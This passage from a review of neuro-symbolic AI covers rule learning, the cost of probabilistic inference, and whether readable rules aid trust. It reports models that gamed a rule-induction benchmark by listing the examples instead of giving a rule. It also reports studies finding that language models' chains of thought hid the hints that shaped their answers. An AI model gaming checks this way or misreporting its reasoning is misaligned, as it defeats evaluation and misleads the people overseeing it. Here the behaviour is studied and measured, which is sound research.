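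Even a channel that settles doesn't behave quite like the rule it resembles. SoftReason combines evidence by averaging over all 20 possible middle terms. If exactly one of them supports a conclusion, with a strength of 0.9, the channel gives that conclusion a value of 1 − 0.1^(1/20), or about 0.11, whereas an ordinary probabilistic rule would give 0.9. This may do little harm when the system only has to rank possible answers, but the value can't be read as the probability that the conclusion is true.

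SoftReason correctly answered 94.3% of the questions in KVQA, a standard collection, while the best earlier system in the comparison answered 62.4%. This large gain is hard to attribute to the rules. The earlier systems relied on a separate program to identify the people in the photographs. SoftReason also doesn't use the database after training, and a photograph doesn't show where someone was born, so the network must have stored many such facts in its weights. It did better on two-hop questions (98.2%) than on one-hop questions (93.2%), but one would expect the reverse if combining facts were the difficult part. Only about a fifth of the test questions needed two hops, and none needed three.

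AbdAlmageed doesn't report how the system performs without its rule channels, or list any of the rules it learned. Until someone does, the result is good evidence for training the whole system together, but fairly weak evidence that the system learned to deduce.

### Language models as rule writers

Large language models are a much simpler source of rules, because a developer can just ask for them. When Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to combine family relations, it got 62% of the rules right. A current model would presumably get nearly all of them right, since kinship is common knowledge. Finding a rule that nobody has written down is harder, because the model has to infer it from data.

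*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) describes SLR-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a rule from examples. A program creates a hidden rule and generates trains that do or don't satisfy it. The model receives facts about each train, such as the colour and length of its cars, and a label of eastbound or westbound. It then has to write a rule in the programming language Prolog that separates the two groups. A simple hidden rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a long car". Harder ones involve counting, comparing cars or applying a rule repeatedly. Another program runs the model's rule on all the trains, so the scoring needs no human judgement.

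The benchmark has 20 levels in four tiers. The next table gives scores as of July 2026 from the research group's website, AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*.

| Model | Valid syntax | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 95% | 31% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 99% | 85% | 52% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 98% | 71% | 54% |
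| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% | 50% |

All four models almost always write valid Prolog, but even the best finds a correct rule for only about half of the hardest problems. The wrong rules tend to be too broad or too narrow. Scores are rising quickly, though. GPT-4o solved almost nothing above level 10, while GPT-5 solved most of levels 11 to 15. The leaderboard has no scores for Claude or GPT-6 models, which may well do better.

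Some models passed by listing the examples ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound") instead of giving a rule. A simple check accepts such a list because it labels every train correctly. AIML-TUDA catches this by renaming the trains and running the answer again, since only a real rule still works with the new names. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, gave such lists on 368 of 1,000 problems at its medium setting, while GPT-5 did so on four and Gemini 3 Flash on none. The accuracy figures in the table exclude these answers.

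Even a genuine rule that passes may differ from the hidden one. If the only eastbound train has a long red car and the only westbound train has a short blue one, "has a long car" and "has a red car" both pass. On the first five levels, Helff and colleagues mostly prevent this by making the trains identical except for the facts that matter. From level 6, the trains vary freely, so more unintended rules can fit by chance, although having more trains also rules out more of them. Testing the rule on new trains would be stricter.

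Conventional search may help on the hardest problems. *ReaComp* (2026), which uses language models to build symbolic solvers, reports that its language-model methods got much worse from level 11. One fell almost to zero on levels 16 to 20, where a solver kept 30% to 50% accuracy. GPT-5's score is at the top of that range, so the solver's advantage may not hold against stronger models.

The checking program can also be used to train models. Helff and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, on hidden rules from the benchmark's training problems. Its accuracy on levels 6 to 10 rose from 7% to 54%, and its CLUTRR score rose from 25.5% to 32.1%, although it hadn't trained on family stories. They also improved a small model by reinforcement learning, using the checker to supply the reward, and neither method passes a gradient through the logic.

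Researchers can also pretrain a network on rule learning itself. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, describes a network that takes as input statistics about each condition, such as how often it holds in positive and negative examples, rather than its name. The trained network can therefore work on a new domain without retraining, whereas ∂ILP has to be trained from scratch for each task.

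### Writing rules for images

SLR-Bench supplies clean facts, but with images, a rule writer also has to decide which concepts to use. In *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model lists features from a sample of training images, and the language model GPT-4o-mini combines them into rules with up to three conditions. For each new image, a vision-language model estimates the probability that each condition is true. A rule's score is the lowest probability among its conditions, and each image class gets the score of its highest-scoring rule.

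Looking at the images first matters because a language model given only the name of a class tends to produce general facts about the topic. For basophils, a type of white blood cell, an earlier method produced the condition "presence of allergic response". Basophils do take part in allergic reactions, but no one can see that in a picture of a cell. For satellite photographs of dense housing, the method produced "high demand for housing", which is sensible but also useless for recognising the image.

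The table shows accuracy with LLaVA-1.6, one of the vision-language models tested.

| Images | Model alone | With rules written from class names | With rules written from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 10.1% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Skin conditions | 36.7% | 38.2% | 48.7% |
| Land use, first collection | 38.7% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Land use, second collection | 27.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Animals and plants | 61.3% | 61.3% | 63.5% |

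Rules based on the images helped on all five collections, but 19.4% is a very poor score for blood cells, which come in eight classes. The models are old, and newer ones would probably write better rules and check them more reliably. The system's final answer is based on a weighted average of the rules' score and the vision-language model's own prediction, so it can choose a class that scores poorly on the rules.

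A conventional rule learner needs accurate concepts just as much. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) trained a network to describe CLEVR's pictures of simple shapes and passed the descriptions to Popper, a program that searches for rules. With concept labels for 1% of the images, the network named colours correctly 22% of the time, yet Popper still found the rule "contains a yellow sphere". It found "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere" only once the network had about a quarter of the labels and got 82% of colours right. Finding "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" required labels for 75% of the images. When a rule has more conditions, the network's errors have more chances to hide the pattern, so learning complicated rules requires a better perception network.

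### Gaps, ambiguities and exceptions

Kinship tables and hidden train rules have no exceptions, but most everyday rules do. In the NoRA example, John lives in Rome, so the rule that underage children live with their parents implies that his mother, Mary, lives there too. That conclusion is false if John attends a boarding school and Mary lives in Naples, even though every step is valid.

A programmer can add "unless the child is at boarding school", but other children live with grandparents or have parents who live apart. Each new exception needs a concept that the perception network may never have learned to detect. A conventional solver such as Clingo can at least handle rules with exceptions. It concludes that John lives with his mother unless it can derive an exception, and it drops that conclusion if someone adds the fact that he is at boarding school. SoftReason can't do this, because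 each round of reasoning can raise the value of a fact but never lower it.

The rule that a son's uncle is one's brother is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which side of the family the uncle comes from. A system could give this rule a weight of 0.5 and the rule about children a weight of 0.95. That is reasonable when nothing more is known, but it treats two different problems alike. If the story gives the side of the family, the right answer is certain, and a weight of 0.5 ignores that information. A longer rule that includes this condition would be better, but finding one means searching the 160,000 candidates instead of the 8,000.

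Missing rules cause a different kind of failure. An exact reasoner with no written or learned rule for a stepfather's brother gives no answer, whereas a language model would probably make a sensible guess. Chen and Ma avoided such gaps by completing their learned table from the benchmark's own rules, which a developer in a new domain couldn't do.

Exceptions are especially hard to learn from examples because they look like mistakes in the data. If one schoolchild in 50 attends boarding school, a training set of 100 children contains about two boarders. A learner that tolerates errors will probably treat both as mislabelled, and one that must fit every example may invent a rule about something else the two children share, such as having a sister. A language model trained on text about boarding schools could suggest the exception without data on either child. Someone would still have to check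 the suggestion, but that takes far less data than discovering the exception.

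## Whether logical inference stays affordable as problems grow

Each exception to a rule adds another concept to the reasoning problem, and each uncertain concept multiplies the number of ways to read the input. Two digit images have 100 possible readings, five have 100,000, and fifteen have a million billion. A probabilistic reasoner such as DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the readings that lead to an answer, and the computation this requires limits the size of problem it can handle.

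### Why the exact sum is hard

Computer scientists call this sum a weighted model count. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example with three yes-or-no concepts, A, B and C, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The rules require that A or B is true, and that C is true whenever B is. Four of the eight possible assignments obey both rules:

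| A | B | C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |

The weighted model count is their total, 0.475. Listing the assignments is easy with three concepts, but a hundred yes-or-no concepts have about 10³⁰.

Weighted model counting is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class #P. This class consists of counting problems, such as how many ways there are to complete a half-empty Sudoku grid. No known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most theorists believe none exists.

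Training needs the gradient of the sum, which is no easier to compute than the sum itself. In the example, the slope for C is the total with C true minus the total with C false, or 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and each of those totals is another weighted model count. Maene and colleagues also prove that no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation of the gradient in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

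### When a running total is enough

These results are for the worst case, but some problems have a structure that makes the sum easy. *Dolphin* (Naik, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that adds digit images one at a time and keeps only the probability of each running total. Two digits have 19 possible totals, so adding a third image takes 19 × 10 = 190 multiplications. Adding five images takes 940 multiplications in all, and adding fifteen takes 9,590.

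The result is still exact because the images already processed affect the answer only through their total. A total of 9 has the same effect whether it came from a 4 and a 5 or from a 9 and a 0.

Most sets of rules have no summary this small. Suppose twenty images must show twenty different symbols. A program that reads them one by one has to store which symbols have already appeared, and there are about a million possible sets. With forty symbols there are about a trillion. Sudoku is worse, because the program has to track a separate set for every row, column and block.

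### Compiling the rules into a circuit

Compiling the rules into a circuit, as DeepProbLog does, can be extremely slow, but it happens only once for a given set of rules, so the time it takes is spread over thousands of training steps. Each calculation then gives an exact answer in time proportional to the size of the circuit, but the circuit can grow exponentially.

In *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024), the circuit for adding two numbers made of digit images has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. Part of this growth comes from the number of possible sums, which rises from 19 for one-digit numbers to 1,999 for three-digit numbers. But addition only needs to pass the carry from one column to the next, and the compiler evidently didn't take full advantage of this.

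KLay makes circuits run faster. Graphics processors (GPUs) work best when they perform the same operation on many numbers at once, while a circuit is an irregular web of small calculations. KLay sorts the nodes into layers so that a GPU can compute all the nodes in a layer in parallel. On a circuit with about a million nodes for finding a path across a game map, this cut the time for one training calculation from 18.9 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds on the same GPU. The neural network took 2.8 milliseconds, so the logic was no longer the slow part. These times exclude compilation.

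### Keeping only the most probable proofs

By default, Scallop keeps only the *k* most probable derivations, or proofs, of each answer, which can change which answer ranks first. Suppose a network gives one image a 60% chance of being a 4 and a 40% chance of being a 5, and gives a second image a 55% chance of being a 4 and a 45% chance of being a 5. The sum 8 has one proof, with probability 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. The sum 9 has two, with probabilities 0.27 and 0.22, so its true probability is 0.49, the highest of any sum. If *k* is 1, the system counts only the 0.27 proof for 9 and returns 8 instead.

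Keeping three proofs would fix this case, but five digits can add up to 22 in 6,000 ways. An untrained network gives all of them similar probabilities, so the three most probable contain only about a two-thousandth of the total probability. On digit sums, Naik and colleagues found that a version of this method scored 72 percentage points lower on average than multiplying and adding probabilities. On handwritten formulas, keeping proofs scored 42 points higher. They suggest proofs helped there because each one records which images a result depends on, so the training signal goes straight to those images.

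Biberstein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lobster*, go further and keep only one proof in all four of their tasks that involve training. Lobster runs existing Scallop programs on a GPU. One proof seems to be enough when an answer usually has one good explanation, such as a single dashed line connecting two dots. They also tried ProbLog, the exact reasoner that DeepProbLog extends, on analysing computer programs and predicting how RNA molecules fold, and all but one of its runs exceeded the two-hour limit.

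### Sampling, and training a network to do the sum

A system can also estimate the sum by sampling. It draws readings according to the network's probabilities and counts how often the rules give the right answer. This takes little compute and is correct on average, but it is almost useless when the right answer rarely comes up. If only one reading of 20 yes-or-no concepts fits the label and the network gives each concept a probability of 0.5, the system needs about a million samples to find that reading once.

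Sampling improves as the network becomes more confident. When Maene and colleagues trained a system to add four-digit numbers, the sampled gradients were no use until about the 700th training step, after which they closely followed the exact ones. But on larger problems, the network may never reach the point where sampling helps. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, sampling helps only once the network has all but a roughly constant number of concepts right, so the share it must get right grows with the number of concepts.

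They also compared approximations on formulas from a model-counting competition, scoring each gradient from 0 for no help to 1 for exactly the right direction. Ordinary sampling scored between 0 and 0.04, even with 10,000 samples. Fuzzy logic with the product formula scored between 0.54 and 0.64. Their own method, which samples only from assignments that satisfy the rules, scored between 0.72 and 0.82, but it relies on a solver that can take exponential time. In another test, on 33 of the easier formulas, none of the fast methods could train reliably, although exact solvers handle these formulas easily. Competition formulas may be harder than typical neuro-symbolic tasks, but the result is a good reason to try exact inference before approximating.

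Another approach is to train a second neural network to predict the result of the sum. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) creates training examples for this network with a program that generates probabilities for the concepts, draws a reading from them and runs the rules to get the answer. The program can produce unlimited examples without any images. The perception network then learns through the second network instead of through the logic.

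A-NeSI learned to add two 15-digit numbers, while DeepProbLog ran out of time at four digits. A-NeSI got 76% of the sums right when it took the most likely digit for each image and added the resulting numbers in the ordinary way. That is about what one would expect from reading 30 digits with 99% accuracy each. The second network's approximation was good enough for training, but accuracy fell to between 55% and 62% when that network predicted the sum itself.

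Long addition is also a favourable test, because only the carry passes from one column to the next, so an exact program that worked column by column could find the probability of a given 15-digit sum with a few hundred multiplications. A-NeSI did much worse at finding the path with the lowest total weight across a map, where its accuracy fell from 95% on a 12-by-12 grid to 17% on a 30-by-30 grid. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), which reviews the method, lists as another significant limitation that someone has to choose in advance what kinds of probabilities to train it on.

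### What faster software has achieved

The next table compares training times for the newer and older systems. The last row covers one pass through the training data, and the others cover a full training run. Scallop and DeepProbLog run their logic on CPUs.

| Task | Graphics processor | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 15 digit images | RTX 2080 Ti | Scallop, 2.1 hours | Dolphin, 2.6 minutes |
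| Handwritten formulas of up to 19 symbols | RTX 2080 Ti | Scallop, 51 hours | Dolphin, 4.5 hours |
| CLUTRR, trained on up to four hops | A100 | Scallop, 2.2 hours | Dolphin, 15 minutes |
| Are two dots connected? | RTX 2080 Ti | Scallop, 41 hours | Lobster, 32 hours |
| Sum of two two-digit numbers | RTX 4090 | DeepProbLog, 5.4 minutes | KLay, 1.25 seconds |

Lobster was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop across its eight applications. It gained much less on the connected-dots task because the neural network already ran on the GPU and took much of the time. Dolphin's training time rose almost in proportion to the number of digits, from 54 seconds for five digits to 157 seconds for fifteen. Logic Tensor Networks, which stored every combination of digits, took 93 seconds for five digits and ran out of memory at ten.

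These improvements make it practical to train many systems that were previously too slow, but exponential growth soon outpaces faster hardware. KLay's addition circuit became 80 times larger when the numbers went from two digits to three. If it kept growing at that rate, a thousandfold speedup would allow fewer than two more digits. Dolphin's results on digit sums are more encouraging because its program avoids this growth.

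### When the solver is the cheap part

If the facts are certain, exact logic has nothing to sum and can need far less computation than a large neural model. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen demonstrated this on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (September 2026). Their router sorts questions into arithmetic, algebra, logic and word problems. It sends the first three kinds to conventional solvers and only word problems to Phi-4-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters.

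The solvers took 1 to 11 milliseconds per question and made no mistakes. Phi-4-mini alone, limited to 30 tokens, took 3 to 6 seconds on the same kinds of question and got about half right. Word problems took over two minutes each. Overall, the router answered 98.3% of questions correctly, compared with 72.0% for the best agent, which had the model write a Python program for each question.

The test had only 100 questions, 25 of each kind, and the kinds were easy to tell apart. Both the router and a simpler classifier sorted every question correctly. Logic questions account for 21 points of the 26-point gap between the router and the agent, and the router's logic solver was designed for that dataset's sentence style. Sorting is harder when the categories overlap. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes a router that chose the intended solver for 86% of 500 logic problems, but for only 53% of those from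 PrOntoQA.

The energy savings also depend on the token limit. Sadhu and colleagues report that the router used 2.8 times less energy than the agent with the 30-token limit, at which it scored 78.0%. To reach 98.3%, it needed up to 512 tokens for each word problem and used about 50% more energy than the agent. Almost all of that energy went to the language model, so the solvers used very little.

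Larger systems can spend much more of their time on logic. In the hardware paper *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured six systems that combine neural networks with symbolic or probabilistic reasoning. That reasoning took 35% to 64% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, it accounted for 64% of the time but only 19% of the arithmetic, because logical operations access memory irregularly and leave most of a GPU idle.

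Wan and colleagues propose a special processor that they expect to run neuro-symbolic systems 12 to 50 times as fast as two existing GPUs. They estimated this from a detailed design and a simulator, not a finished chip. They have an interest in showing that ordinary hardware is inadequate, since they design the alternative. Even so, they report that AlphaGeometry is more than twice as efficient as language models that reason in long chains of thought. Logic can be the slowest part of a system and still save time overall if the logic replaces enough text from a language model.

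### Which problems stay affordable

Exact logic is clearly efficient for arithmetic, algebra and if-then deductions from known facts. A large neural model has to write out its steps for these problems, which takes longer and may introduce mistakes. Some logical puzzles remain hard even when every fact is certain, but conventional solvers can solve many large ones.

Logical inference over uncertain facts remains practical when a small summary can replace the full list of possible interpretations, as in digit sums, or when one proof contains most of the probability, as it often does in CLUTRR. It can require too much computation when many uncertain concepts constrain one another, as in large Sudoku grids made of images. No approximation tested so far seems dependable across such problems.

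Logical inference requires the most computation during training. A trained system can take the most likely value of each concept and apply the rules once, as A-NeSI does, although this loses accuracy if the network is often unsure. The full sum matters most while the network is still learning its concepts, which is also when differentiable logic is most useful.

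## Whether readable rules make results more trustworthy

People can read the rules behind a neuro-symbolic system's answers, which might make it worth using even where a large neural model is just as accurate. This argument depends on four claims, any of which can be false even if the others are true. The rules shown have to be the ones that produced the answer, and they have to be correct. The concepts in the rules have to match their names. Seeing the rules also has to help people make better decisions about when to rely on the system.

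### One decision to stop

Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its camera shows a person crossing under a green light, but the network has learned to label pedestrians as red lights, a reasoning shortcut that never led to a wrong action in training. It gives "red light" a probability of 97% and "pedestrian" 2%. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.03 × 0.98, or about 97%. The car therefore stops, with this explanation:

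- There is a red light.
- If there is a red light, the car must stop.
- So the car must stop.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and stopping is the right thing to do, but the first premise is false.

| Question | Answer for this stop |
|---|---|
| Did the stated reasoning produce the decision? | Yes. Without the "red light" reading, the probability of stopping would be 2%. |
| Is the rule right? | Yes. |
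| Does the concept mean what its name says? | No. "Red light" also covers pedestrians. |
| Does the explanation help people rely on the car wisely? | Only if they compare it with the scene. |

A passenger who can see the green light would notice the mistake at once, but an engineer reading a log would see a correct stop with a sensible reason. The engineer might then conclude that the network is ready for the ambulance that may cross red lights.

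### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A system like DeepProbLog computes its answer through the derivation itself, so anyone can remove a premise, run the rules again and see how the answer changes, as in the first row of the table. A language model's chain of thought, however, may omit what determined its answer.

In an early demonstration from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations justified that choice without mentioning the pattern. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers at Anthropic found a similar problem in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. They added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model mentioned the hint 39% of the time.

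How often a model mentions a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. In another experiment, reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A single percentage therefore can't describe how honest a model's written reasoning is in general.

Hints are also a special case, because they let the model answer without solving the problem. When a problem is too long for a transformer to solve in one pass, at least some of the written steps must contribute to the answer. Even then, the chain of thought can leave out something important, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's final answer doesn't always come from its chain of thought.

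A model that calls a solver has a real derivation, but its translation of the problem into the solver's input is as opaque as any other language model output. Chen argues that this isn't a fundamental problem, since people judge an argument by whether its premises lead to its conclusion, not by how the speaker's brain retrieved the premises. That seems right for judging whether an argument is logical, but less helpful for deciding whether to believe its conclusion, which also depends on whether the premises are true.

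### When a differentiable reasoner loses this advantage

Differentiable reasoners can lose much of this advantage over a chain of thought, partly because of the methods that make them trainable. SoftReason, for instance, can blend thousands of rules in a single channel, so a person who reads only the highest-weighted rule may miss most of what produced the answer.

Combining many weak proofs causes a similar problem even when every rule is definite. Suppose the camera detects 20 dim shapes beside a road at night, and the network gives each a 10% chance of being a pedestrian. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one pedestrian is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the car stops. The full explanation is a list of 20 proofs, none of which is convincing on its own. Showing only one of them ("shape 7 is a pedestrian, 10%") would not explain why the car stopped.

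Scallop's usual setting keeps only the three most probable proofs, which a person could easily read. But three proofs with a 10% probability each give a combined probability of only 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the car stops only when the probability exceeds 50%, it would drive on, so in this case the shorter explanation comes with a worse decision.

Systems trained with the semantic loss completely lose the advantage of readable rules if their developers discard the rules after training. The network may have learned to behave as the rules require, but it does not use them to produce its answers. Printing a rule next to an answer would then be a rationalisation, much like the explanations that Turpin and colleagues collected.

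Concept-RuleNet, an image classifier built by Sinha and colleagues, answers by mixing its rules' scores with a vision-language model's prediction. In their example, the vision-language model scores the wrong type of blood cell slightly higher, by 52% to 48%. A rule for the right type scores 95%, and the mixture corrects the error. The mixture can also produce an error that the rules alone would have avoided. In an invented case, the vision-language model gives the wrong type 90% and the right type 10%, while the rules give them 30% and 95%. If the rules have a fifth of the weight, the wrong type wins by 0.78 to 0.27. The system could then display a rule for the wrong type, even though the rules scored the right type higher.

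A system can be too large for a reader to follow even when its logic is exact. Chen's network for medical records has 640 logic gates. Anyone can look up what each gate does, but Chen doubts that a person could follow the reasoning through all of them. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer, but mathematicians accept it because independent programs checked every step and experts examined the statement it proves. An exact derivation can therefore be trustworthy without being readable, if people can check its inputs and outputs.

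### Finding wrong rules and wrong concepts

People can find bad rules by reading them, such as a rule that a daughter's aunt is one's sister, or a rule that tests for an "allergic response" in a picture of a blood cell. Programs can also find some faults. In SLR-Bench, renaming the trains exposed answers that only listed the examples. But readers need to know the subject to spot a bad rule, and a missing exception is harder to notice than a false statement.

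Most of the evidence about correcting concepts comes from concept bottleneck models. In these, one network predicts named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and a second stage uses only those concepts to choose an answer. The second stage is usually a learned network rather than a set of written rules, so these models are related to neuro-symbolic systems but have no logical reasoner.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an example of how inspection can work. A model labelled a picture "barbershop" mainly because it had detected "a sign that says barbershop", but the picture contained no such sign. Deleting that concept corrected the answer.

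Larger tests usually simulate the person who corrects the model. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces groups of predicted concepts with their true values and finds that the new models' accuracy rises with each group. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds one concept to the description of each image and reports gains of 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes that the model most often got wrong. But the experimenters took that concept from the image's true class, so they had to know the answer already. Both results show that the models respond to good corrections, but neither shows whether people would make those corrections.

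In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images of skin conditions each, with help from a model that was right about 70% of them. The participants could see concepts such as "plaque" and "scale" and adjust each one with a slider. Seven of the twelve made 93 adjustments, and only 14 of those changed the model's diagnosis. The participants who made adjustments were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

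In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the player's card total and the dealer's first card. Of the 52 players who could adjust the concepts, 23 did so, but this did not significantly improve their decisions.

In the two studies, people's changes mostly made the concepts more accurate but mostly didn't improve the models' answers. The exception was a blackjack model that Furby and colleagues had deliberately made less accurate. They conclude that the models weighed the concepts differently from how users did. People also used the sliders to explore, often moving one and then moving it back, so not every change was an attempt to fix an error.

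A reasoner with explicit rules has an advantage here, because its answer must be right if its rules are right and a person corrects every concept. Correcting only some of the concepts doesn't guarantee a right answer. In the driving example, an attentive passenger might remove the false "red light" without noticing that the system also missed the pedestrian. That correction, though accurate, would make a safe decision dangerous by lowering the probability of stopping from 97% to 2%.

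People also have limited time to check concepts. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a way to rank them so that a person can start with those most likely to change the answer. In one example, correcting a single concept fixed the model's rating of a review. Ranking helps only if people can tell whether a concept is right, and the judges in the leaf study often disagreed about that.

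### Why a verified rule may prove little

Formal verification means proving that a system has some property in every possible case, instead of testing a sample. This can be easy when the rules use named concepts. The driving example has two yes-or-no concepts, so there are four possible combinations. The concept "pedestrian" is true in two of them, and the rules give "stop" in both. A program can therefore prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true.

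But the proof is about the network's concept of a pedestrian, which may not match the people on the road. If the network misses one pedestrian in 200 when there is no other reason to stop, the car will fail to stop in about 50 of 10,000 such encounters, even though the proof is correct. Mohsenvand's proofs about ancestors also assumed that the layer received the right facts.

A reasoning shortcut makes this problem worse because its errors are systematic. A verifier could prove that, in an emergency, the ambulance never drives on while the concept "pedestrian" is true. But with the network described above, that concept stays false when a person is crossing, so the ambulance drives on without violating the theorem. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrongly learned concepts undermine both verification and the system's explanations.

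Proving the property for images would require a formal definition of which images contain a pedestrian. Nobody has written a satisfactory one, which is a large part of why developers use neural networks to detect pedestrians.

Verification is still useful for finding contradictions and gaps in the rules. In the simplest case, if the rules are sound and the network misses at most 0.5% of pedestrians, the car should fail to stop for at most 0.5% of them. But that figure is statistical, and it holds only for roads and weather like those in the test.

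### What people do with explanations

Even a true explanation is useful only if it leads people to accept more of the system's right answers and reject more of its wrong ones. If it leads them to accept more answers of both kinds, right and wrong, it only makes the system more persuasive.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from law-school admission tests. Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions, but in the ones that Bansal and colleagues examined, the AI was more accurate than the people using it, so people could have done better still by always accepting its advice. The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate.

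On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and they scored 88% when an explanation highlighted the words behind the answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on book reviews or law-school questions either. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations helped people by about 5% when the AI was wrong, and most people found its mistakes easy to spot.

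Researchers in the Netherlands tested if-then rules more directly in 2021, using a fictitious system that advised people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. In one experiment, 45 healthy people imagined themselves as patients and saw either a rule behind each piece of advice, a similar past case, or no explanation. Those who saw rules were better at identifying which factor had decided the advice, and they felt they understood the system better. But they were no better at predicting its advice in new situations.

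In the other experiment, with 45 different people, the system's advice was right only two-thirds of the time because some of its rules were wrong. For example, it recommended a higher dose above 31°C when the correct threshold was 26°C. People who saw the rules followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanation, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions. The increase was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had excluded one unusual participant. Still, the experiment is a useful warning, because participants had received feedback on the system's mistakes before the test began.

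Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test with language models. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most of them couldn't solve, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. The participants were split into five groups of 25 and earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly.

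| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reading the chain of thought raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. That description fits the one-sided argument better. Arguments on both sides gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, and the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven answers, which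 could easily be chance.

The same participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the chain of thought the least helpful. How well people feel they understand a system therefore seems to be a poor measure of whether an explanation works. The insulin experiments also suggest this.

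In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers inserted errors into chains of thought and asked people how much they agreed with the model and trusted it. People who noticed an error reported much less trust, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people who had read a flawless chain. Omissions were the hardest errors to notice. A formal derivation can't skip a step, but it can lack an exception that nobody wrote down, and a reader may miss that just as easily.

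The results were more encouraging in blackjack, where players who saw the model's concepts chose significantly better moves than those who saw only its recommendation. With the accurate model, the two groups, of about 13 people each, scored 91.0% and 84.6%. But that model alone matched the strategy guide 98.9% of the time, so the players would have done better by always following it. Bansal and colleagues had warned about this situation.

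None of these experiments tested a system with a differentiable reasoner. One of the closest is *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022), in which a neural network outputs a logical rule to explain its answer. Three paid annotators predicted the answers from these rules, and their predictions matched the model's more closely than when they saw explanations based on weighted features. That suggests the rules were clear, but it doesn't show whether people could tell when the model was wrong.

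*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) includes a conventional symbolic planner as well as language models. People's trust in the symbolic planner rose from 5.7 to 6.3 on a seven-point scale during the study. Trust depended mainly on whether the plans were correct, and explanations added little.

Readable rules might still do better than the explanations in these experiments, because their premises can be much easier to check. Judging a page of physics takes almost as much knowledge as solving the problem, while anyone looking at the road can check "there is a red light" in a second. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, people liked that rules showed the logic of a decision. But long rules were no longer simple, and one participant complained that a short rule for identifying a bird "could apply to so many other birds". Some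 also wanted to see the relevant part of the picture, which would be sensible to add to the car's explanation.

### Evidence from real use

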